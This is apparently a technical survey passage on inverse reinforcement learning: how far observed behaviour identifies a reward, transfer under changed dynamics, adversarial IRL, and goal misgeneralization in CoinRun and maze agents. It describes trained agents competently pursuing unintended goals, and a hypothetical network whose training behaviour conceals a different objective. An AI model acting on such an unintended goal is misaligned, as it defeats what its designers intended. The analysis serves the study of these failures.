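In one suitable pair of rewards, the first gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. The second gives −1 for a move straight right but 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give 0 for moves straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to go right yields an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The averages for the other three directions also match. Without slipping, an agent optimising the first reward goes right and one optimising the second goes left.

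Robots trained in simulation face a version of this problem, because the simulator's dynamics never quite match those of the real world. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result applies to any data that can be computed from the values $Q(s,a)$, including both optimal and noisy policies.

### When the discount factor changes

Potential shaping causes a similar problem if the agent that uses the reward has a different discount factor from the agent whose behaviour revealed it. In the chain from the previous section, going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 one step later. The shaped reward shifts these amounts between steps using a potential of 10 at $s_1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 1.8 under both rewards.

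With a discount factor of 0.4, going right is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the original reward, so going left, which is worth 1, is better. Under the shaped reward, going left is still worth 1, but going right is worth 9 + 0.4 × (−8) = 5.8. The shaping terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.4 they add (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 to the value of going right.

With a larger potential, even a tiny change in the discount factor can change the optimal action. If the potential at $s_1$ is −100, the shaped rewards are −90 for going right and 102 for the last step. Going right is still worth 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.78 at 0.89. This changes the optimal action under the shaped reward, although going right is worth 1.78 under the original reward at the same discount factor.

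Skalse and Abate use a three-state example much like this one and prove that the problem is general. Data that determine the reward only up to potential shaping with one discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policy with another. The only exception is an environment in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state. The agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't change which policy is optimal.

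### The same potential in two representations

If the discount factor is again 0.9, but going right in the chain now ends the episode immediately with a reward of 0, going left becomes the better choice. Whether an agent that optimises the shaped reward goes left depends on how its reward is stored.

If the reward has one entry for each state and action, the entry for going right from $s_0$ is still 9, so the agent goes right. If it has one entry for each transition, the 9 applies only to going right and arriving at $s_1$, which no longer happens. Going right from $s_0$ now ends the episode, and the shaped reward for that transition is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent correctly goes left.

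With state-action entries, the shaped reward is

$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$.

The entry still uses the expectation under the old dynamics, so in the new environment it is off by $\gamma(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')])$. In the chain, this error is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9.

Per-transition shaping does not cause this error. Skalse and Abate prove that two per-transition rewards give the same ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. This ranking does not depend on the dynamics, which only determine which distributions the agent can produce.

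Even an observer who infers rewards for whole transitions cannot determine the reward for going right and ending the episode. In the original chain, going right never ended the episode, so the data contain no information about that reward, and S'-redistribution allows it to take any value. The value of 0 came from the original reward and the potential, and an observer knows neither.

Restricting rewards to states and actions removes S'-redistribution, since the reward can no longer vary with the next state. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, their theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies. Potential shaping remains in the averaged form above, but it offers only one free number per state, whereas S'-redistribution offers a free choice for every state-action pair whose dynamics changed. For example, if two actions in different states both used to lead to $s_1$ and now both end the episode,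 the shaping error is the same for both. The inferred reward can therefore still imply the wrong policy, but the stronger conclusion that it can imply anything depends on rewards that refer to the next state.

The restriction also helps only if the true reward has the restricted form. Designers can convert any task to this form by adding states to the environment, but Skalse and colleagues note that an observer may have no data about those states.

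These are all worst-case results, and an observer with good prior knowledge could do better. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm which favours sparse rewards, with few non-zero entries, may succeed if the true reward is likely to be sparse. In the chain, however, this preference could lead to the wrong reward. Among the state-action rewards that fit soft-optimal behaviour in the original chain, exactly three have a single non-zero entry: 0.8 for going right, −0.8 for going left, or about 0.89 for the last step from $s_1$. The true reward has two non-zero entries, so an algorithm that selects the sparsest fit would reject it. When the environment is changed so that going right ends the episode, none of the three makes going left the better choice.

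### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

An influential early attempt to learn transferable rewards came from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy $\pi$ so that the discriminator mistakes its steps for the expert's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

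$D(s,a,s') = \dfrac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}$,

where $f$ is a learned function that serves as the reward.

If training succeeds completely, the learner matches the expert and $D$ is ½ everywhere. An unrestricted $f$ then equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action, which is the advantage if the expert is soft-optimal. Such a reward favours doing what the expert did in the old environment. The reward of −0.8 for going left in the chain is an advantage of this kind, but it leaves out the entropy bonus.

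Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$.

The function $h$ can absorb the shaping, leaving $g$, which depends only on the current state, as the reward to use in other environments. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition called decomposability.

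If another state-only reward produces the same behaviour as the true reward, the two must differ by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. This difference cannot depend on the action, so all the states that the agent can reach in one step from $s$ must have the same potential. Two such states are linked, as are any two states connected by a series of links. If every state is linked to every other, as the condition requires, the potential is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. The three-cell corridor satisfies the condition. From the left-hand cell the robot can stay or move to the middle, which links those two cells, and from the middle it can reach either end, which links the ends.

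Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the correct policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. In their counterexample to other rewards, an agent can visit A and earn 1 on the way back, or visit B and lose 1. An equivalent reward function instead rewards the action that leads to A, so if the two actions swap destinations, an agent optimising it keeps visiting B. This establishes the claim for rewards that depend on the state and action. The claim is too strong for rewards that can also depend on the next state, because per-transition potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

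#### The maze and the disabled ant

In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while a policy trained on the state-action version's reward did only slightly better than random.

Fu and colleagues then tested their method on two simulated physical tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only the state-only version of their method consistently led the point to the goal. The state-action version had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. GAIL, an imitation method that copies a policy directly from the expert, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps, scored −40.2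 with state-action rewards and −41.8 with state-only rewards.

In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The ant trained on the state-only reward found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
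| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

The comparison with GAIL supports transferring rewards instead of policies, since the copied policy had been nearly optimal for the healthy ant. GAN-GCL is a less informative comparison because it did badly even on the original tasks. The inferred reward was useful, but it produced only about 40% of the score that the true reward did.

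Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard simulated half-cheetah running task, adversarial IRL scored 1839.8 with state-action rewards and 891.9 with state-only rewards.

#### Later criticism

Cao and colleagues found the decomposability condition imprecise about the role of actions, and on some readings insufficient. If the agent has only one action and every transition is possible, all states are linked, but an observer learns nothing about the reward from watching the agent. When transitions are random, each action constrains only the average potential of the next states, so the observer needs to see enough different actions to separate the potentials of those states. Cao and colleagues prove that linkage is necessary and sufficient if the environment is deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly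 independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several later studies in which the method imitated experts poorly or learned rewards that transferred poorly. Transfer remained poor when researchers replaced the original training algorithm with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang and colleagues trace this to an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's action probabilities, and hence on the old environment's dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that optimises return alone and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment.

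The derivation assumes an expert that maximises reward without an entropy bonus. If the expert is soft-optimal, as in the original theory, the extra term cancels. The traces of the old environment in the learned reward therefore come from a mismatch between the expert and the behavioural model.

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing decomposability with the condition that $P - I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They give a three-state environment in which all states are linked but the condition fails. The middle state leads with equal probability to itself and to two states that the agent can never leave. But the one-action environment of Cao and colleagues also satisfies the new condition, so this condition cannot be sufficient either.

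### Trained agents after a change in dynamics

The transfer theorems describe an optimiser that takes a reward into a new environment and works out a new optimal policy there. Trained agents may not do this. Suppose an agent in the chain has learned to go right, but going right now ends the episode with no reward. The agent's behaviour will then depend on what kind of agent it is.

A fixed policy maps each state to an action and does not respond to the change, so the agent keeps going right whether it was trained on the original reward or the shaped one. If two training rewards lead to the same policy, the ambiguity between them has no effect on behaviour under any dynamics. The agent can still fail badly, like the ant with the copied policy, because the actions it learned no longer suit the environment. An agent that chooses actions from a frozen table of action values also keeps going right,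 because the entries for right and left remain 1.8 and 1 whatever going right now leads to.

A planner is different if it re-optimises an internal objective using an updated model of the world. The transfer theorems apply directly to such a planner. Good behaviour in training shows at most that its objective belongs to the right equivalence class. If its objective matches the original reward, it would now go left. If its objective simply assigns 0.8 to going right, it would have behaved identically in training but would now go right.

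The theorems prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. A planner with rewards of −549 and 551 for two outcomes of the same action may be improbable, but it is easier to imagine an objective that values an action which used to be a means to an end. The theorems also assume that the planner's world model reflects the change. If the model is outdated, even a planner with the original reward would go right, because the model would still predict that this leads to $s_1$.

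An agent that keeps learning receives its reward from outside. Its designers know that reward, so they have no ambiguity to resolve and can calculate the new optimal policy. Take a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and entries of 1.8 for going right and 1 for going left. Under the original reward, the next time it goes right it receives 0, which lowers that entry to 0.9, so it switches to going left. If the designers had stored the shaped reward by state and action, it would instead receive 9 for going right, which would raise the entry to 5.4.

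The table below shows what each agent eventually does in the changed chain. The columns refer to the internal objective for the planner and to the training reward for the other two agents.

| | Original reward | Shaped, stored per transition | Shaped, stored per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Right | Right | Right |
| Planner with an updated world model | Left | Left | Right |
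| Agent that keeps learning | Left | Left | Right |

The last two rows are the same because both agents re-optimise a reward. Designers know which column applies to the agent that keeps learning, but they usually don't know which applies to the planner. They can still choose a poor reward for the continuing learner. On the slippery grid, either of the two rewards would train an agent to go right, but if the slipping stopped, an agent still learning from the second would turn around. The learner must also keep exploring, or it may never learn that an action it has stopped taking now earns more reward.

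We cannot tell which kind of agent we have just from knowing that training has ended, because a network with frozen weights might still plan, or adapt to what it observes during an episode. If the agent went left in the changed chain, that would suggest it had taken the change into account. Going right would be harder to interpret, because a fixed policy, a planner with an outdated model and a planner that values going right for its own sake would all go right.

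## Several environments: when behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant

A second environment can help an observer tell apart rewards that fit an agent's behaviour equally well in the first. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine a reward up to an added constant by watching soft-optimal agents with that reward in two sufficiently different environments. The constant does not affect the behaviour of an agent that acts forever.

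### Every reward that fits one policy

Let the temperature $\lambda$ be the weight that a soft-optimal agent gives to its entropy bonus. Let $V(s)$ be the most the agent can expect from state $s$, including entropy bonuses, and let $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ be what it can expect if it starts with action $a$. Its policy is

$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big([Q(s,a) - V(s)]/\lambda\big)$.

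Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives the reward in terms of $\pi$ and $V$. The observer can estimate $\pi$ by watching the agent, but has no access to $V$. Cao and colleagues show that any function $v$ of the state can take its place:

$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$.

We can check this by substituting the reward into the equation that defines the agent's values, $V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. If $V = v$, each term of the sum becomes $\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side equals $v(s)$ and the equation holds. Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only solution. The reward therefore produces exactly the observed policy, whatever $v$ is.

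The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$. Setting $v = 0$ leaves $R = \lambda\log\pi$, the kind of reward that unrestricted adversarial IRL learns. This reward gives the agent no reason to consider the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to select one reward from the class, and acknowledge that this does not remove the ambiguity.

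In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, a reward for each state and action is 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. The remaining 100 degrees of freedom are the values of $v$, one per cell. One of these degrees of freedom is the harmless constant, since setting $v$ to $c$ everywhere adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward. The other 99 can matter when the dynamics change.

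### Adding a second environment

Suppose two rewards both fit the agent's behaviour in both environments. According to the formula, their difference must have the form $w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$ in the first environment and $\tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$ in the second, where the tildes mark the second environment's discount factor and dynamics. But the rewards are the same in both environments, so for every state and action,

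$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$.

This is a linear system with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state. Suitable constant functions always solve it. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant in every solution. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant.

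For example, suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, and can press a button or leave it alone. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. In the first environment, the button is disconnected and the next state is A with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.

Suppose that in the second environment the button is still disconnected but the next state is A with probability 0.25. The dynamics have changed, but the agent still has no influence over them, so it presses the button half the time in both environments. Any reward that depends only on the state would produce this behaviour, including a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the observer learns nothing new about the reward from the second environment.

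If the button is connected in the second environment, pressing it in A raises the probability of staying there from 0.25 to 0.75. In A, an agent rewarded for being in B then presses it about 36% of the time, and one rewarded for being in A about 65%. The left-hand side of the system of equations is the same whether or not the agent presses the button, but pressing it in A changes the right-hand side by $0.9 \times 0.5 \times (\tilde w(A) - \tilde w(B))$, up to sign. This difference must therefore be zero, so $\tilde w$ is constant and the reward is fixed up to a constant.

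Changing the discount factor can also fix the reward up to a constant, even if the dynamics stay the same. The system then implies that $\gamma w - \tilde\gamma\tilde w$ has the same expected value after every action in a given state. If the actions are varied enough to make this combination constant, substituting it back shows that $w - \tilde w$ is constant too. Since the discount factors differ, $w$ must also be constant. Two agents with different discount factors would reveal the reward in the environment with the connected button, but not in the one where the button does nothing.

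Even a single agent in a single environment can reveal its reward if it has a deadline. Suppose the agent with the connected button knows when the episode will end, and receives nothing for the state it ends in. On its last move it presses the button half the time, because the next state no longer matters. One move earlier, in A, it leaves the button alone 61% of the time, and from this an observer can work out how much more the agent values B than A. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which an observer can identify a reward that does not change over time from behaviour over a finite horizon. There must be some time at which the agent could have reached any of the states, and its actions must be able to produce enough different patterns of time spent in each state.

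### A test for pairs of environments

It is hard to tell directly from the definition whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a condition that a computer can check. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$.

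Here $P^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations in the system. There are $2|S|$ unknowns, and behaviour cannot determine the constant, so the rank is at most $2|S| - 1$. In the button example, the rank is 2 when the button is disconnected in both environments, and 3 when it works in the second.

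Ordinary environments often pass this test. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank reached its maximum of 35 for all 100 random seeds. In a 100-cell grid where moves sometimes went astray, changing only the amount of noise or only the discount factor was enough to recover the reward.

The test always fails if the environment contains a variable that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather or a stock market index. Suppose an agent receives an extra reward on sunny days. It gets this bonus whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't affect its behaviour in any environment where it can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents is then not enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

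An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the data gives the correct soft-optimal policy in the new environment if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow the set of candidate rewards any further. They tested this on a grid with wind whose direction the agent could not control. Observing agents in four environments with different wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution, although the reward remained unidentified.

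They found something similar in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed for identification, but data from two environments with small fluctuations still predicted the firm's behaviour when the fluctuations were much larger. The observer could also recover the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment.

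Predicting behaviour in arbitrary new environments requires more information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that must also keep certain safety costs below a limit. They prove that the inferred rewards all give the same optimal behaviour under every small change in the dynamics, and under any safety limits, if and only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. However small the permitted changes, they include a pair of environments where any two rewards that differ by more than a constant give different optimal behaviour in at least one of the pair.

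Safety limits can also prevent an observer from identifying the reward in the usual way. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 2, but may choose the second at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, it would choose the second action 88% of the time. The limit lowers this to 75%, and the agent would behave the same way if the action were worth 3. An observer who did not know about the limit would infer a difference of only about 1.1 between the two actions.

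### When agents are only nearly optimal

The rank condition either holds or fails, but an observer with finite data also needs to know how much a small error matters. Suppose pressing the connected button in A raises the probability of staying there from 0.25 to only 0.26. The pair still satisfies the condition, but an agent rewarded for B now presses the button 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for one rewarded for A. An observer would need roughly 50,000 visits to A before this difference amounted to two standard errors.

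Either reward would explain a modest amount of data well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose its next state freely, it chooses B 71% of the time if rewarded for B but only 29% of the time if rewarded for A. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a similar two-state example to show that passing the rank test does not guarantee good transfer from approximate data.

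They replace the test with a measure of how different the two environments are. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the second environment has a subspace of its own. Both contain the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The second-smallest, $\theta$, is positive exactly when the pair passes the rank test. If the observed agents come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best achievable return under the inferred reward, then an agent that optimises this reward in any environment with the same states and actions comes within

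$\varepsilon = \dfrac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$

of the best return under the true one. All returns here include the entropy bonus, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem.

These constants can make the guarantee very weak. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor $\exp(2R_{\max}/[(1-\gamma)\lambda])$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\lambda$ is the temperature. For $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the factor is about 485 million, and halving the temperature squares it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the guarantee covers the worst case and that tighter constants may be possible. Their experiments on a windy grid used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each agent. The inferred reward transferred better when stronger winds made the two environments more different.

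They also prove that, for a single observed agent, the inferred reward remains nearly correct if the dynamics change only slightly, with an error that depends on the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. The proof assumes a bounded set of rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so it does not contradict Skalse and Abate's worst-case result for tiny changes in the dynamics.

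### Choosing which environments to observe

Collecting demonstrations often takes more effort than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the observer choose the next environment in which to watch the agent from a fixed list.

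The method first cycles through the list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment where the agent's behaviour would depend most strongly on the aspects of the reward that are still most uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the length of the list. For a method that only cycles through the environments, the corresponding guarantee gets worse as the list grows, even if most environments are redundant.

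The guarantee extends to environments outside the list, but with an additional error for any part of the reward that matters there and that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reduce this error.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The two-phase version, which has the proven guarantee, took about 60 to catch up. Villin and colleagues suspect that its first phase is longer than necessary. When all the environments on the list revealed the same information, choosing between them did not help.

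The method often chose mazes that the agent could not solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal agent wanders at random, which shows that it places equal value on all the cells it can reach. The observer may learn less about these cells from a maze that the agent solves. The experiments used small environments, and the method assumes that the observer knows the agent's temperature and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

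### A learner trained in two environments

The theorems are about observers, but they also have a consequence for training. Suppose designers train a network on a single reward $R$ in two environments that pass the rank test, and its behaviour in each becomes soft-optimal for $R$ at a known temperature. If the same behaviour is also soft-optimal in both environments for another single reward $R'$ at the same temperature, the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that $R'$ can differ from $R$ only by a constant. So if the network is a planner with an accurate world model, and its behaviour in both environments is soft-optimal for one internal objective at that temperature, that objective must be the training reward plus a constant.

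Training in both the original chain and the version where going right ends the episode, for example, would penalise the planner that assigned 0.8 to going right. However, the two versions do not quite pass the rank test. Rewards of $1 + c$ for going left, $c$ for going right and 2 for the last step fit both versions for any $c$, because the agent is in $s_0$ exactly once and collects $c$ whichever way it goes. The value of $c$ would matter only in an environment where the agent could return to $s_0$ or avoid it.

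Real training may not satisfy the premises of this deduction. A trained network will not be exactly soft-optimal, and the bounds above loosen quickly as behaviour becomes more deterministic. An agent that always takes the best action would go right in the original chain and left in the changed one, even if the reward for going left were lowered from 1 to 0.1. But if going right reached $s_1$ only 30% of the time and otherwise ended the episode with no reward, it would be worth 0.54, so the agent would go left under the original reward and right under the lowered one.

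Cao and colleagues also assume that the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. A network trained on images or text encounters only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and its behaviour gives no information about the reward for states that it could not reach in either environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in an inferred reward can fall in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ demonstrations, even if the agent does not visit every state often. But their measure of error ignores aspects of the reward that do not affect the observed behaviour, so the result does not help identify the reward for unreached states.

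Designers must also know the dynamics. If they build a simulator, they may know its dynamics exactly. Otherwise they have to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can make a pair of environments that fails the rank test appear to pass it. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test that allows for such errors. An inaccurate world model would also break the link between the network's objective and its behaviour, like the outdated planner in the previous section.

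The assumption that the network has the same goal in both environments is harder to justify. Suppose the network can tell whether the button is connected, and aims for B when the button is connected and for A when it is disconnected. With the button disconnected, the network can do nothing to reach A, so it presses half the time, just as it would if it were aiming for B. Its behaviour is soft-optimal for the training reward in both environments, so training does not push it to change. If it then enters the environment where it can choose its next state freely, it will choose B 71% of the time if it aims for B there, and 29% of the time if it aims for A.

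We could describe this network as having a single reward that depends on both the state and the environment. The environment is then a variable that the agent cannot influence, like the weather, and the result of Rolland and colleagues implies that the reward cannot be identified. Training in more environments does not help if the network can tell them all apart, because each environment adds its own function $v$, with another free number for every state.

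Designers cannot simply prevent the network from recognising its environment either, because it usually needs this information to behave well. In the chain, it has to favour going right from $s_0$ in one version and left in the other. The deduction works only if the network uses its knowledge of the environment to decide how to pursue its goal, and not which goal to pursue. The theorems do not establish whether training produces such networks, although experiments that vary the coin's position in CoinRun's training levels provide some evidence.

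## CoinRun and maze agents: an ambiguity that training resolved

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it from screen pixels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In all the training levels the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall, so an agent trying to reach the coin would have behaved the same as one trying to reach the end of the level.

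They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The reward had been correct throughout training. In 2022, this was among the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in a deep reinforcement learning agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

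How often such an agent gets the coin does not reliably show its objective, because the coin is often on its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It reached the coin in 59.1% of them, while a script that only made random moves and jumps to the right reached it in 55.5%. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though the coin was visible behind it.

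Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and the behaviour looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of a device with fixed responses. They tested the second condition on simple paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. This calculation is intractable for large environments, so in CoinRun the judgement is based on watching the agent play. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

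*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. A system meets it if it could carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally, so these experiments concern behavioural objectives.

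### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three maze games. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

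In another, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its training goal. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. It's debatable whether this was a mistake, since nobody had specified which feature mattered.

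The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

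### What rewards tell a learner

Langosco and colleagues see this as the learner's counterpart to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. However, an observer in IRL sees only behaviour, while a learner also receives rewards, so we might expect the extra data to remove some of the ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing the exact return of every trajectory that could occur from the starting states determines the reward up to two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state. Shaping changes a trajectory's return by minus the potential of its first state, so a nonzero potential there would change the returns. The second is a mask of unreachable transitions, which lets the reward take any value on transitions that no trajectory from a starting state can include.

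The trajectories of a soft-optimal agent determine its reward only up to the same mask plus S'-redistribution and potential shaping with any potential. Exact returns therefore rule out many rewards that behaviour leaves open. Most learners get even more information, because they receive a reward at each step and not just a total at the end. Shaping would then be visible immediately, leaving only the mask.

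In CoinRun, the ambiguity comes from the mask. Suppose the state includes the layout of the level and the position of the coin. The agent cannot move the coin, so from a training level it can never reach a state in which the coin is somewhere else. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level agree on every transition that can occur in training and differ only within the mask. Neither more training on the same levels nor more detailed feedback about those levels could distinguish the two rewards.

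The theorem describes what someone could infer from the returns, but a standard learner uses the rewards to adjust its policy without inferring a reward function. It can therefore acquire behavioural objectives that contradict the reward data. For example, picking up a key earned nothing in training, so anyone who fitted a reward function to the data would have set the reward for keys to zero. The trained agent still pursued keys, because doing so had been a good way to open chests.

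Shah and colleagues report a similar case, with a wider gap between what the training data showed and what the agent did. Their agent moved around a grid, earning 1 for each apple it collected and losing 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

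Shah and colleagues note that the short episodes contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, since the agent was rewarded for eating apples but never for a shield. So this case, unlike CoinRun, does not depend on a mask. The training reward constrains the agent's behavioural objective only through the agent's behaviour. The objective has to make that behaviour roughly optimal in training, and many more reward functions meet this condition than match the rewards the agent received.

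Even rewards that arrive during the test may not help. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had evidence that it was doing the wrong thing, but it had never needed to act on such evidence in training.

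### One agent instead of a set of candidates

An observer who cannot tell two rewards apart can report both, but training produces a single agent, which either goes for a coin in the middle of a level or runs past it. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with several random seeds ran past the coin to the end of the level, although nothing in the training rewards favoured the end of the level over the coin.

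Armstrong and colleagues tried to build an agent that, like an observer, would consider both possible rewards. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin placed at random, recording what it saw but receiving no reward. Their algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained to maximise the average of the two reached the coin in 65.4% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the right one, and the agent trained on that hypothesis reached the coin in 71.7%.

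The algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not describe how it works, so these results are hard to check. They also cover only one game. They do illustrate that, to get past the mask, the agent needed images from the new kind of level and then a person to supply the missing bit of information, which was in neither the old rewards nor the new images.

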